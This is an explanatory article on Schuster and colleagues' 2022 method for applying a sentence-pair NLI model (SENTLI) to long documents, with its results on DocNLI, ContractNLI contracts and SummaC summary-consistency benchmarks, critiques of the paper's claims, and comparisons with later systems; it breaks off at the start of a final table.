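# Stretching Sentence-Pair NLI Models to Long Documents: The 2022 Paper by Tal Schuster and Colleagues

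## How can a model trained on pairs of sentences judge a whole document?

In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise, which it takes as given, and a hypothesis, which it judges against the premise by picking one of three labels. Suppose the premise is "The museum closes at five on Sundays." The hypothesis "The museum is open for part of Sunday" follows from the premise, so the label is entailment. "The museum stays open until eight every evening" conflicts with the premise, so the label is contradiction. "The museum charges for entry" is labeled neutral because the premise doesn't establish whether it is true.

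The task goes back to the mid-2000s and a series of annual competitions called Recognizing Textual Entailment. It is appealing because many practical problems are easy to frame as NLI. To check a claim against an encyclopedia article, for example, one can use the article as the premise, and a summary can be checked against its source in the same way. NLI has since become less prominent as a benchmark. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that developers now test large language models mostly on broader reasoning exams, so scores on NLI datasets have become scarce. NLI is still used as a component of other systems.

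The practical problems involve long texts, but in most NLI datasets the premise and the hypothesis are only a sentence or two each. In *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (2022), Tal Schuster, Sihao Chen, Senaka Buthpitiya, Alex Fabrikant and Donald Metzler tested how well a model trained on such pairs handles full documents, and groups of documents, without any training on the new task (the "zero-shot" setting). All five were at Google Research, and Chen was also at the University of Pennsylvania. The paper appeared in December 2022 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference held that year in Abu Dhabi. Their method splits the document into sentences, scores each one against the hypothesis, and combines the scores, without changing the model itself.

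### The sentence-pair model

Schuster and his colleagues base their method on one model, which they call SENTLI. They made it by further training T5-large, a general text-to-text network from Google, on five datasets with about 1.65 million pairs in total. Lengths below are in tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes.

| Dataset | Kind of material | Training pairs | Average premise length |
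|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Short descriptions of everyday scenes | 550,152 | 17 |
| MNLI | Sentences from many genres | 392,702 | 28 |
| VitaminC | Claims paired with revised Wikipedia sentences | 370,653 | 43 |
| FEVER | Claims to check against Wikipedia | 178,059 | 48 |
| ANLI | Examples that people wrote to defeat earlier models | 162,865 | 80 |

The datasets differ considerably in size, so Schuster and colleagues drew from them in balanced proportions. Even the longest premises in these datasets are short, and nine in ten of ANLI's have 111 tokens or fewer.

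VitaminC's design suits SENTLI's task. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected Wikipedia edits that changed a fact and had annotators write claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other refutes. One edit raised the sales of Toyota's Prius family from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The claim that Prius sold more than 5 million units is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one, though the two sentences are nearly identical. A model trained only on FEVER changed its verdict in 56% of such contrasting cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised the figure to 86%.

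That sensitivity matters more in a long document than in a single pair. NLI models have a known tendency to predict the label from the wording of the hypothesis alone. This bias causes one error on a single pair, but when a model scores the same hypothesis against 80 sentences, it pushes all 80 scores in the same direction.

The input to SENTLI is a line of text: the word "entailment" and a colon, then the hypothesis, a separator, and the premise. The output is a single letter, "e", "n" or "c", for entailment, neutral or contradiction. The authors do not just take the letter. They read off the network's raw score for each of the three, *s*ₑ, *s*ₙ and *s*꜀, and convert these with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. For entailment:

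*p*ₑ = exp(*s*ₑ) / [exp(*s*ₑ) + exp(*s*ₙ) + exp(*s*꜀)]

Schuster and colleagues warn that the model's scores are not calibrated probabilities. Among pairs with an entailment score of 0.8, the share of true entailments may be far from 80%, especially on unfamiliar kinds of text. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (2023) supports this warning. It followed the 2022 paper in taking the highest entailment score over a document's sentences, and searched for the cut-off that worked best with each of several models. The best cut-off was 0.03 for a T5 model, 0.1 for one based on RoBERTa and 0.2 for one based on ALBERT. A score of 0.15 would therefore count as support with the first two models but not with the third.

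### Why not put in the whole document?

Models of SENTLI's generation typically accept at most 512 tokens, so if the premise is an entire document, anything past that limit is usually dropped. The contracts in the paper's main test average about 2,400 tokens, so a model with that limit would receive roughly the first fifth of an average contract, and not a deciding clause on the last page.

The output also does not show that any text was lost. In *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, Khan and T (2026) tested this on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text, by placing the decisive passage at known positions in long artificial documents. When the passage fell outside the 512-token window, Laya answered correctly 26.4% of the time, against 27.0% for guessing. Its average confidence was 0.57 whether or not the passage was in the window. The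 exact numbers do not carry over to NLI, because the task was multiple choice and the documents were artificial. The lack of warning probably does, since a truncated input contains no sign that anything is missing. Khan and T also point out that Laya's underlying network was originally trained at a length of 8,192 tokens, so the 512-token limit was a configuration choice in this case.

Longer inputs also require more computation. In a standard transformer, the type of network that T5 and nearly all its relatives belong to, every token interacts with every other, so the number of interactions grows with the square of the input's length. If the document is split into sentences, the number grows only in proportion to how many sentences there are. For example, a contract of 80 sentences with 30 tokens each, plus a hypothesis of 20 tokens, makes a single input of 2,420 tokens and about 5.9 million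 interactions. Splitting it into 80 inputs of 50 tokens reduces that to 80 × 50², or 200,000. Doubling the contract's length would roughly quadruple the interactions for the single input but only double them for the split version. The total reduction in computation is proportionally smaller, because other parts of the network scale with the number of tokens, and splitting increases that number by repeating the hypothesis 80 times. But the 80 runs are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel.

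Schuster and colleagues give two further reasons to split a document into sentences. Single sentences resemble the training data, which should help a model that was not trained on contracts. And when a verdict comes from one sentence, a reader can check the verdict against that sentence.

### From sentence scores to a verdict

Schuster and colleagues score units they call spans, which are sentences or, in contracts, sometimes list items. The first step is retrieval, or finding the spans that bear on the hypothesis. Search systems usually do this by looking for sentences with similar words or meaning. Schuster and colleagues instead use the model's entailment and contradiction scores to rank the spans twice, once by how strongly they support the hypothesis and once by how strongly they conflict with it. They do this because a sentence can closely resemble the hypothesis without supporting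 or contradicting it. For example, a sentence of the form "We discuss later whether X" contains the whole of hypothesis X but is neutral towards it.

The simplest way to a verdict, retrieve-and-predict, reuses those scores. For a document with *m* spans, take the highest score that any span achieves for each label:

E = max(*e*₁, …, *e*ₘ)  N = max(*n*₁, …, *n*ₘ)  C = max(*c*₁, …, *c*ₘ)

If the larger of E and C exceeds a threshold T, the verdict is entailment when E is larger and contradiction when C is larger. Otherwise it is neutral. Schuster and colleagues set T = 0.5 for zero-shot use and note that a user could tune it.

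The rule as printed mistakenly includes N among the labels it chooses from. Almost any long document contains a sentence unrelated to the hypothesis, and a good model will give that sentence a neutral score close to 1. Read literally, the formula would then return "neutral" for nearly every document, even when other sentences contain clear evidence. In the accompanying text, the decision instead depends on the span "with the strongest sentiment towards the hypothesis", which a neutral span cannot be. The sensible reading is that T determines whether there is a verdict at all, and the choice after that is between E and C. The paper's results on contracts would be hard to explain otherwise.

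An example with a three-sentence contract and invented scores shows the difference. The hypothesis is "The Recipient may share Confidential Information with some of its employees."

| Span | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This Agreement takes effect on 1 March. | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 2. The Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to anyone. | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
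| 3. Despite the above, the Recipient may disclose Confidential Information to employees working on the Project. | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.03 |

Here E = 0.81, N = 0.98 and C = 0.86. The literal formula returns neutral because of a sentence about a date. The rule in the prose returns contradiction because C is greater than E. That result is better because it is based on a relevant sentence, but it is still wrong. Span 3 makes an exception to span 2, so the contract does allow the sharing. No rule that considers one sentence at a time can detect this, because the two sentences have to be read together.

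Reranking, the paper's partial remedy, applies when some span's entailment or contradiction score exceeds T. It takes the K spans with the highest entailment scores and the K with the highest contradiction scores, joins them into one short premise, and runs SENTLI again on the original hypothesis. Because order might affect the result, it runs once with the entailing spans first and once with the contradicting spans first, then averages the scores. In the example with K = 1, the new premise consists of spans 3 and 2. If the two orders give entailment scores of 0.74 and 0.66 and contradiction scores of 0.18 and 0.26 (again invented), the averages are 0.70 and 0.22, and the verdict changes to entailment.

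Schuster and colleagues tried K = 1 and K = 5 on contracts. With K = 5, the joined premise can hold ten spans, or about 300 tokens at the typical sentence length, which is nearly four times the average premise in ANLI. They describe such inputs as only "slightly longer" than the training data, which seems to understate the difference. The joined premise is still far shorter than the contract, and nearly everything in it should be relevant.

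### Most sentences are irrelevant

Taking the maximum over many spans has a weakness that a test on single pairs would never reveal. In a contract of 80 sentences, perhaps one or two bear on any given hypothesis, and sometimes none do. The model has to recognise all the others as neutral. Suppose it is very good at this and gives a false alarm, meaning an entailment or contradiction score above T, on only 1% of irrelevant sentences. If 80 irrelevant sentences each carry that risk independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

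1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

So a model that classifies 99% of irrelevant sentences correctly would still raise a false alarm in more than half of such documents. Lowering that share to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.06% per sentence, or one in 1,560. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but sentences in one contract share vocabulary and phrasing, so errors probably cluster, which lowers the share of documents affected at a given error rate. False alarms also do the most damage when the document does not address the hypothesis at all, because where real evidence exists, a false alarm has to outscore it to change the result. Still, the calculation shows why Schuster and colleagues care so much about the neutral label, and why they used a version of FEVER whose neutral claims come with evidence retrieved by a search. Such evidence is presumably close to the topic but doesn't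 settle the claim, like most sentences in a contract.

### A first test: DocNLI

The paper's first trial on longer text uses DocNLI, a dataset by Yin, Radev and Xiong (2021). Its documents are mostly news articles, and its hypotheses range from one sentence to a few hundred words. Yin and colleagues assembled it from existing resources, mainly collections of articles with human-written summaries. A real summary counts as entailed by its article. To get negative examples, they automatically altered summaries by replacing words, swapping names and dates, or substituting a newly generated sentence. The dataset has two labels, "entail" and "not entail", and about 12% of the 267,086 test pairs are entailed.

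Schuster and colleagues removed the small part of DocNLI that came from ANLI, which was in SENTLI's training data. They then gave SENTLI each document whole and counted the verdict as "entail" whenever the entailment score exceeded the threshold T. They measured performance with F1(E), which combines precision (the share of "entail" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of true entailments that the model identifies).

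| System | Training on DocNLI | F1(E) on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | .199 |
| SENTLI, T = 0.5 | None | .345 |
| SENTLI, tuned T | 500 examples, for the threshold only | .408 |
| Longformer-base | Full training set | .444 |
| RoBERTa-large | Full training set | .613 |
| T5-large | Full training set | .618 |

Schuster and colleagues overstate the zero-shot result when they call it "competitive with some supervised models". The only supervised model with a close score is Longformer, a network built for long inputs, and SENTLI stays below it even with a tuned threshold. T5-large, which has the same architecture but was trained on the task, scores 21 points higher. The comparison with chance also makes SENTLI look slightly better than it is, because a system that always answered "entail" would score about .22.

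At T = 0.5, SENTLI finds 80% of the true entailments, but only 22% of its "entail" verdicts are correct. At the tuned threshold of 0.95, recall drops to 59% and the precision implied by the F1 score rises to about 31%. One would expect the best threshold to be this far from 0.5 when scores are uncalibrated and entailment is rare in the dataset.

Schuster and colleagues point out that DocNLI labels a text by where it came from, not by whether it is true, so an altered summary might still agree with its article. This probably explains little of the gap, because Yin and colleagues checked 200 altered summaries by hand and found none that was true of its article.

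Length explains more, since scores fall steeply as the hypothesis gets longer, as they did for the supervised models of Yin and colleagues. A longer hypothesis usually makes several claims, any of which the premise might not support. To isolate the effect of premise length, Schuster and colleagues looked at the 5,932 test cases with a hypothesis of at most 20 tokens. On these, SENTLI held up well with premises much longer than any it had trained on, but its scores dropped sharply near the input limit, where truncation begins.

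As expected, splitting the document helped when the hypothesis was short and the premise was longer than 512 tokens. On these cases, the same SENTLI model scored .21 with the document as a single input and .41 with retrieve-and-predict. The gain could come from recovering evidence that truncation had removed or from using inputs that look more like the training data, and the test does not separate the two. Reranking did not improve the score further, which Schuster and colleagues suggest may be because of the two-label format.

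Other groups' results on DocNLI suggest that the benefit extends to trained models. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *R2F*, split both texts into sentences, picked five premise sentences for each hypothesis sentence by word overlap, and trained a RoBERTa-large model on the selections. It reached an F1(E) of 64.28 on a scale of 100, against 61.21 for the same network on the truncated text. A longer input window did not help by itself, at least with the networks of 2022. In the same paper, Longformer, which has a longer window, scored 43.39, against 55.41 for a RoBERTa model of the same size class.

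When Wang and colleagues replaced the selected sentences with random ones, the average F1 over the two labels fell only from 74.22 to 70.98. Most DocNLI examples are labeled "not entail", and a model can get these right without finding the right passage. A good score on DocNLI is therefore weak evidence that a method finds the right sentences, and contracts with marked evidence are a better test of this.

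### What one sentence cannot show

Schuster and colleagues acknowledge three main limits. They trained and tested only on English. Their method scores each sentence without the surrounding text, so it may be unclear what a pronoun refers to, and the method has no direct way to combine facts from several sentences. They report that this rarely mattered in their applications, where most sentences made sense alone.

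The number of sentences needed to support a claim depends on the material. In one DocNLI example from Wang and colleagues, a single sentence about Hurricane Andrew needs two separate sentences of the article to support it, one for the deaths and damage and another for the power cuts. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *WiCE*, which checked Wikipedia sentences against the web pages they cite. Even after each sentence was split into smaller claims, fully or partially supported claims relied on an average of 1.9 sentences of evidence.

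Kamoi and colleagues also tested the stretching technique. They kept the rule of taking the highest score but changed the size of the pieces from single sentences to groups of consecutive sentences of up to 256 tokens. With a T5 model trained on ANLI, F1 rose from 48.0 to 64.3 on whole Wikipedia sentences and from 77.6 to 83.4 on the smaller claims. The model and its training stayed the same, so splitting the document into single sentences had lowered accuracy. More recent designs use several sizes. HallDetect, from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), divides a document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces and scores a claim against all of them, which takes at most 31 runs of the NLI model per claim, however long the document is.

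## How well does the method read contracts?

The paper's main test uses ContractNLI, a collection of 607 non-disclosure agreements. Koreeda and Manning (2021), in *ContractNLI*, gathered them from web searches and US securities filings, and compared every contract with the same 17 hypotheses, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination of Agreement." For each pair of contract and hypothesis, annotators chose entailment, contradiction or "not mentioned", the dataset's name for neutral. For the first two labels, they also marked the spans that justify the choice, usually one or two and at most nine. A computational linguist decided the final labels, and paralegals reviewed the wording of the hypotheses.

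The test set has 123 contracts and 2,091 contract-hypothesis pairs: 968 entailments, 220 contradictions and 903 pairs where the contract does not address the hypothesis. Across the whole dataset, 86% of the contracts exceed 512 tokens.

Koreeda and Manning trained their own system, Span NLI BERT, on 423 of the contracts. It splits a contract into overlapping windows so that every span appears whole, with some surrounding text, in at least one of them. The network predicts whether each span is evidence and predicts a label for each window. To label the whole contract, the system averages the windows' label probabilities, giving more weight to windows where it predicts evidence. In the search for good settings, large models that used this weighting averaged 80% accuracy, while those that weighted all windows equally averaged 45%, so irrelevant text is evidently a problem for this design too.

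Besides F1(E), both papers report F1(C), the same score for contradictions. Koreeda and Manning compute each score for each of the 17 hypotheses and then average the results. The test set has 220 contradictions, or about 13 per hypothesis, so a few contracts can change F1(C) noticeably.

### Finding the evidence

Without any training on contracts, SENTLI ranked a marked span first 61% of the time. Schuster and colleagues put the rate for random guessing below 1%. With about 80 spans to choose from, it should be slightly above 1%, but either figure is far below 61%.

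Span NLI BERT, a trained system, does much better. Koreeda and Manning measured how many spans a user would have to read, in order of the system's scores, to reach the first piece of evidence. The average was between 1.01 and 1.16, depending on the settings and the kind of evidence, which means the top span was evidence at least 84% of the time. They measured this on the development contracts, so the comparison with SENTLI's 61% is rough.

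A reviewer usually wants most of the evidence, and precision at recall 0.8 measures how well the system performs at that level. The threshold is lowered until the system has found 80% of the marked spans, and precision is the share of all the spans it returned that are marked.

| Retriever | Trained on ContractNLI | Precision at recall 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | No | .057 |
| BERT embeddings | No | .083 |
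| SentenceT5 embeddings | No | .311 |
| SENTLI | No | .412 |
| SENTLI, fine-tuned | Yes | .580 |
| Span NLI BERT-large | Yes | .793 |

With a precision of .412, SENTLI returns roughly three irrelevant spans for every two relevant ones, while Span NLI BERT-large returns about one irrelevant span for every four relevant ones. Schuster and colleagues suspect that fine-tuned SENTLI lags because of how they built its training data. For neutral cases, they gave it a single random span from each contract and did not use the rest of the document.

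The untrained retrievers in the table other than SENTLI rank spans by similarity to the hypothesis, so they can rank irrelevant clauses highly. In one example from the paper, the contract contradicts the hypothesis "Confidential Information shall only include technical information." SentenceT5, a network that turns sentences into vectors for comparison, ranked a clause about using Confidential Information only for the Project first and a clause about licences second. Both discuss confidential information, and the first also contains the word "only", but neither addresses what the term covers. SENTLI gave its highest contradiction score to the definition, under which confidential information means "any information of whatever form relating to the Project". It gave its highest entailment score to a stray fragment, "You the subject-matter expert", which is unsurprising because nothing in the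 contract supports the hypothesis.

Dechtiar, Katz and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *RagHarnessDebugger*, where they gave two language models extracts of about 800 tokens, a third of an average contract. When ordinary word matching chose the extracts, the models labeled 77.8% of pairs correctly. When Jev, a commercial classifier, reranked the passages against the hypothesis, they labeled 80.3% correctly. On a separate set of 22 contracts, the figures were 77.0% and 79.8%. With the whole contract, the models scored 80.3% on the first set and 78.3% on the second, so they were at least as accurate with the reranked extracts as with the full text. The models had their reasoning modes switched off, and a model that reasons at length might make better use of the full text.

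### Reaching a verdict

The next table gives the classification results. The last row comes from Koreeda and Manning and does not appear in Schuster and colleagues' comparison.

| System | Trained on ContractNLI | F1(C) | F1(E) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SENTLI, retrieve-and-predict | No | .257 | .573 | .415 |
| SENTLI, reranking, K = 1 | No | .363 | .659 | .511 |
| SENTLI, reranking, K = 5 | No | .404 | .652 | .528 |
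| T5-large | Yes | .512 | .691 | .601 |
| SENTLI, fine-tuned | Yes | .521 | .754 | .637 |
| SENTLI, fine-tuned, reranking, K = 1 | Yes | .537 | .741 | .639 |
| Span NLI BERT-large | Yes | .357 | .834 | .595 |
| DeBERTa, first trained on CUAD | Yes | .405 | .859 | .632 |

Reranking raises the zero-shot average by 27%, and most of the gain comes from contradictions. Reranking puts the most supportive and most conflicting spans side by side, so one would hope for this result. For the fine-tuned model, reranking adds only .002, and K = 5 lowers the average to .619. Perhaps a model fine-tuned on contracts makes fewer of the errors that reranking corrects, though Schuster and colleagues did not test this.

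Schuster and colleagues describe the zero-shot models as competitive with Span NLI BERT. Their average scores are competitive with the smaller version of Span NLI BERT, which reached .526, but not with the large one. The average also combines very different results for the two labels. With reranking, zero-shot SENTLI beats Span NLI BERT-large by almost five points on contradictions but trails it by eighteen on entailments.

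### When someone else finds the evidence

To separate zero-shot errors in finding the right spans from errors in reading them, Schuster and colleagues gave SENTLI only the marked evidence and left out the pairs labeled "not mentioned". Its average rose from .415 to .782, with an F1(C) of .661 and an F1(E) of .904, so SENTLI reads legal sentences fairly well once it has the right ones. Not all of this gain can be attributed to better retrieval, because removing the neutral pairs also makes the task easier.

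The paper compares this .782 with .736 and .713 for two systems labeled "SpanNLI", and concludes that sentence-pair models outperform a model trained on long inputs. The labels are wrong. Those F1 scores match, to the third decimal, the ones Koreeda and Manning report for "Oracle NLI", ordinary BERT classifiers that received the hypothesis joined with the marked evidence. Span NLI BERT, which had to find its own evidence, is listed separately in that experiment and averaged about .64 in the base version and .66 in the large one.

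The correct labels make the comparison fairer because they give both sides the evidence, but they also mean that no system in it reads a long document. The result therefore cannot show that sentence-pair models are better than long-input ones. It shows that T5-large with general NLI training reads contract evidence better than BERT with contract training. The underlying network probably explains part of the difference, since a T5-large trained only on ContractNLI scored .893 in the same test, far above BERT with the same kind of training.

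### The state-of-the-art claim

Schuster and colleagues write in their abstract that they reach state-of-the-art performance on ContractNLI. This claim depends on the fine-tuned model's .639, compared with a best zero-shot average of .528. A reader could easily mistake it for a zero-shot result because it appears next to a description of "direct zero-shot applicability".

On these numbers, the method is tied with Koreeda and Manning's strongest system in the dataset paper. That system used DeBERTa, a newer network than BERT, already trained on CUAD, another annotated set of contracts. Its average is .632, only .007 below the .639 that Schuster and colleagues report for the best of their three fine-tuned variants. The F1(C) of Koreeda and Manning's system had a standard deviation of .016 over three runs, enough to move its average by .008. Schuster and colleagues give no spread for their own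 scores.

SENTLI and DeBERTa make very different errors. SENTLI scores 13 points higher than DeBERTa on contradictions but 12 points lower on entailments. A company that wants warnings about clauses that break its policy might prefer SENTLI. But the test set contains more than four entailments for every contradiction, so a user who wants the most correct verdicts overall would probably prefer DeBERTa. So would a user who also needs the evidence, because even without CUAD, DeBERTa had a precision of 0.859 at recall 0.8, compared with 0.580 for fine-tuned SENTLI.

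### Exceptions and separated evidence

The invented contract in the previous section had a ban in one sentence and an exception in the next, as real agreements often do. Koreeda and Manning annotated their development contracts for such features and found an exception in a different span from the general rule in 7% of contract-hypothesis pairs. Someone reviewing a contract checks all 17 hypotheses, and 44% of the contracts had at least one pair with a separate exception. Another 12% of pairs had the rule and its exception within one span, where a sentence-pair model receives both together.

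Exceptions also hurt Span NLI BERT, despite its longer windows. When the exception was outside the span, the system was right 90% of the time if the contract had the usual label for its hypothesis, but never if it had the less common one. The second group can have included only a handful of contracts, so the zero is weaker evidence than it looks. But accuracy also fell for exceptions within a span, from 77% to 40% on the less common label.

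Evidence was in separated spans in 28% of pairs, and 81% of contracts had at least one such pair. This suggests that Schuster and colleagues are too optimistic about contracts when they say most sentences make sense alone. Their example comes from Wikipedia. Many spans in contracts are list items that get their subject, or even their "shall not", from a line further up. The clause that SentenceT5 ranked first in the earlier example begins "use Confidential Information only for the Project" and does not say who must do so.

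Still, 28% probably overstates the damage, because the annotators also marked redundant evidence, and one strong span is enough for a correct verdict. Span NLI BERT found its first piece of evidence slightly faster when the evidence was separated, although in some settings it took longer to find all of it.

Definitions could cause similar trouble. A contract may allow access only for "Representatives", and whether that includes outside advisers depends on a definition pages away. Koreeda and Manning found such cases no harder than others, but every one had the most common label for its hypothesis, so a system could get them right without using the definition.

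### The same contracts in 2026

Current language models can read an entire non-disclosure agreement at once, so the original reason for splitting it no longer applies. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, gave the full test contracts to ten open-weight models without training them on the task. They compressed the models to run on consumer hardware and asked each one for a short explanation and a label. They also retrained Span NLI BERT and got nearly the same scores as in 2021, so the old baseline is sound.

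Gemma-4 26B, from Google DeepMind, did best, with an accuracy of .812, an F1(C) of .443 and an F1(E) of .808. Its F1 average of .626 is well above zero-shot SENTLI's .528 and slightly below the fine-tuned model's .639. The improvement on zero-shot SENTLI comes mostly from entailments. SENTLI does surprisingly well on contradictions for a 2022 model. With reranking, its zero-shot F1(C) of .404 is higher than that of eight of the ten newer models, and its fine-tuned score of .537 is higher than all of theirs. These comparisons assume that the two groups computed the scores in the same way, which seems likely, since both say they adopted the dataset paper's metrics.

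In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems, including larger commercial models, by asking for all 17 labels of a contract in one request. The table shows recall for each label for five of these systems.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, entailment | Recall, contradiction | Recall, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.2% | 91.7% | 61.4% | 79.4% |
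| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82.6% | 90.0% | 71.4% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.4% | 90.5% | 55.0% | 80.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.8% | 93.6% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| Jev | 77.4% | 86.9% | 77.3% | 67.2% |

Schuster and colleagues report no accuracy for SENTLI, and accuracy can't be compared with an F1 average, so these results don't show how far behind SENTLI is. They do show that the neutral label is still the main difficulty. Judging by its recalls, GPT-6 Astra made about 380 errors, about 260 of them on pairs where the contract does not address the hypothesis. Claude Sonnet 5 was more cautious about finding an answer in the text, which may be why it missed nearly half of the contradictions.

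Accuracy can be compared with that of Koreeda and Manning's DeBERTa system, which scored 89.2% in 2021, six points above the best model in the table. Training on the dataset still makes a large difference. In *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence* (2026), Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues trained the small open model Qwen3.5-9B on only the contracts' labels, which raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%.

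Some of that advantage comes from the fixed list of hypotheses. A rule that ignores the contract and only looks up the expected label for each hypothesis scores 65.9%. Koreeda and Manning also replaced the text of each hypothesis with an arbitrary symbol, so Span NLI BERT could learn what the symbol meant only from the labels. Accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 84.9%. A trained system can therefore do well by learning each of the 17 hypotheses separately, but this would be of little use to a lawyer whose question is not on the list. The zero-shot scores are a better guide to performance on such a question.

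Irrelevant text can mislead a model that reads the whole contract at once, a problem that sentence-by-sentence scoring partly avoids. In *HARDEN*, Kumaran, Singhal and colleagues (2026) rewrote contracts and other test cases to make them harder while trying to keep the correct answer the same. In one example they only added introductory recitals and closing formalities to an agreement, and the largest of their three Qwen3.5 models fell from ten correct answers in ten attempts to three. They searched for versions that the model would fail on, so this result doesn't estimate ordinary performance. In retrieve-and-predict, added boilerplate doesn't change the scores of the existing sentences, so it can only do harm if one of the new sentences produces a false positive.

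Splitting the contract into spans also guarantees that SENTLI's evidence is real text from the contract, although SENTLI can still pick the wrong span. Nayakanti and colleagues asked language models to quote the passages behind their verdicts, and checked the quotations on the pairs where annotators had marked evidence. GPT-5.2 was the most accurate of the models they had not trained, at 80.8%, but all of its quotations appeared word for word in the contract in only 48.7% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less accurate, at 77.1%, but all of its quotations were exact in 70.9% of cases, and they agreed better with the human annotators' choice of evidence.

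## Can it tell whether a summary is faithful to its source?

In the contract test, every hypothesis was a single sentence. A summary usually has several, and one invented detail makes it unfaithful even if the rest is accurate. To check factual consistency, meaning whether the source supports everything in the summary, Schuster and colleagues split the summary into sentences too. Each one becomes a separate hypothesis, and its score is its highest entailment score against any source sentence. They then combine these scores by taking either the average (soft aggregation) or the minimum (hard aggregation). With the minimum, one poorly supported sentence is enough to give the whole summary a low score.

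### Average or minimum?

Suppose an article reports that a city closed a bridge after engineers found cracks in it, but doesn't mention costs. Summary A reads: "The city has closed the bridge. Engineers found cracks in two supports. Repairs will cost $4 million." Summary B is faithful, but its last sentence rewords the article so heavily that the model gives that sentence too low a score. The scores are invented.

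| Summary | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented cost) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| B (all supported) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the average accepts both summaries and so misses the invented cost. The minimum catches it but also wrongly rejects B. A cut-off of 0.7 for the average, or 0.2 for the minimum, would classify both summaries correctly, so the results depend a good deal on how the cut-off is tuned.

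No cut-off for the average works at every length, though. If A had ten sentences and the other nine scored 0.95, its average would be 0.86, well above B's. The minimum becomes too strict as summaries get longer, because each extra sentence is another one the model might underrate. If it underrates 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other, the minimum will reject 14% of faithful three-sentence summaries and 40% of faithful ten-sentence ones.

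Kamoi and colleagues had this problem when they combined scores for the separate claims within a Wikipedia sentence. They found the minimum too sensitive to the model's mistakes, so they used the harmonic mean. Low scores reduce it more than they reduce the ordinary average. In the example above, the harmonic mean is 0.16 for A and 0.60 for B, so a cut-off of 0.5 would work.

Schuster and colleagues change soft aggregation slightly when they use reranking, which runs the model a second time on the strongest spans. They score each summary sentence by its entailment score minus its contradiction score, plus the threshold T. Adding T makes no difference once the cut-off is tuned, but subtracting the contradiction score means that a sentence the source contradicts loses about twice as many points as one the source never mentions, although both make the summary unfaithful.

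### The SummaC results

The averaging method comes from *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021). Earlier attempts to check summaries with NLI models had done little better than guessing, and Laban and colleagues attributed this to giving the model whole documents. In their example, a model gave a three-sentence summary an entailment score of 0.91 even though the article did not support the last sentence. The sentences got 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04 when scored separately, for an average of 0.67.

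They also built a benchmark from six datasets of news summaries that people had labeled as consistent or inconsistent with the article. The share of consistent summaries ranges from 7% in one dataset to 91% in another, so they measure balanced accuracy. This is the average of the share of consistent summaries that a method accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects, so guessing scores 50.

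Schuster and colleagues kept the zero-shot SummaC method and replaced only its NLI model with SENTLI. They tuned the cut-off for each dataset on its validation data. The last column of the table shows SummaC's trained version, which they left out of their comparison.

| Dataset | SummaC, zero-shot | SENTLI, soft | SENTLI, reranking, soft | SENTLI, reranking, hard | SummaC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
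| CoGenSumm | 70.4 | 79.3 | 79.6 | 80.5 | 64.7 |
| XSumFaith | 58.4 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 66.4 |
| Polytope | 62.0 | 52.4 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 62.7 |
| FactCC | 83.8 | 89.5 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 89.5 |
| SummEval | 78.7 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 81.7 |
| FRANK | 79.0 | 82.1 | 80.4 | 78.4 | 81.6 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 73.5 | 74.4 |

SENTLI raises the average by 1.2 points despite a fall of almost 10 on Polytope. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Polytope's labels explain the fall, because they count a summary as inconsistent if it adds or omits content compared with the reference. An NLI model checks whether the source supports what the summary says, so it shouldn't penalize omissions. Chance may also contribute. Only about 42 of Polytope's 634 test summaries are consistent, so changing the prediction for one of them moves the score by 1.2 points, and eight such changes could explain the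 whole drop.

Without Polytope, SENTLI averages 77.5 with soft aggregation and 77.2 with hard aggregation, ahead of both the zero-shot SummaC method (74.1) and the trained one (76.8). Hard aggregation's small advantage over soft in the full table therefore comes from Polytope, the one dataset whose labels Schuster and colleagues question, so the benchmark gives no good reason to prefer either rule.

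For each summary sentence, the trained version of SummaC uses the scores of all the source sentences, not just the highest one. It sorts these scores into 50 bins and applies a weight to each bin. Laban and colleagues learned the weights from 10,000 artificial examples and left the NLI model unchanged.

### How much of the source should the model read at once?

Every method in the table splits the source, so these results don't show whether splitting helps. Glover, Fancellu and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* by running the same benchmark with different ways of dividing the source and the summary. Their main NLI model was the best one in the SummaC paper, trained on VitaminC and MNLI, and they repeated most of the tests with two RoBERTa models. "Whole" means up to 500 tokens of the source.

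| Source | Summary | VitaminC + MNLI | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 72.3 | – | – |
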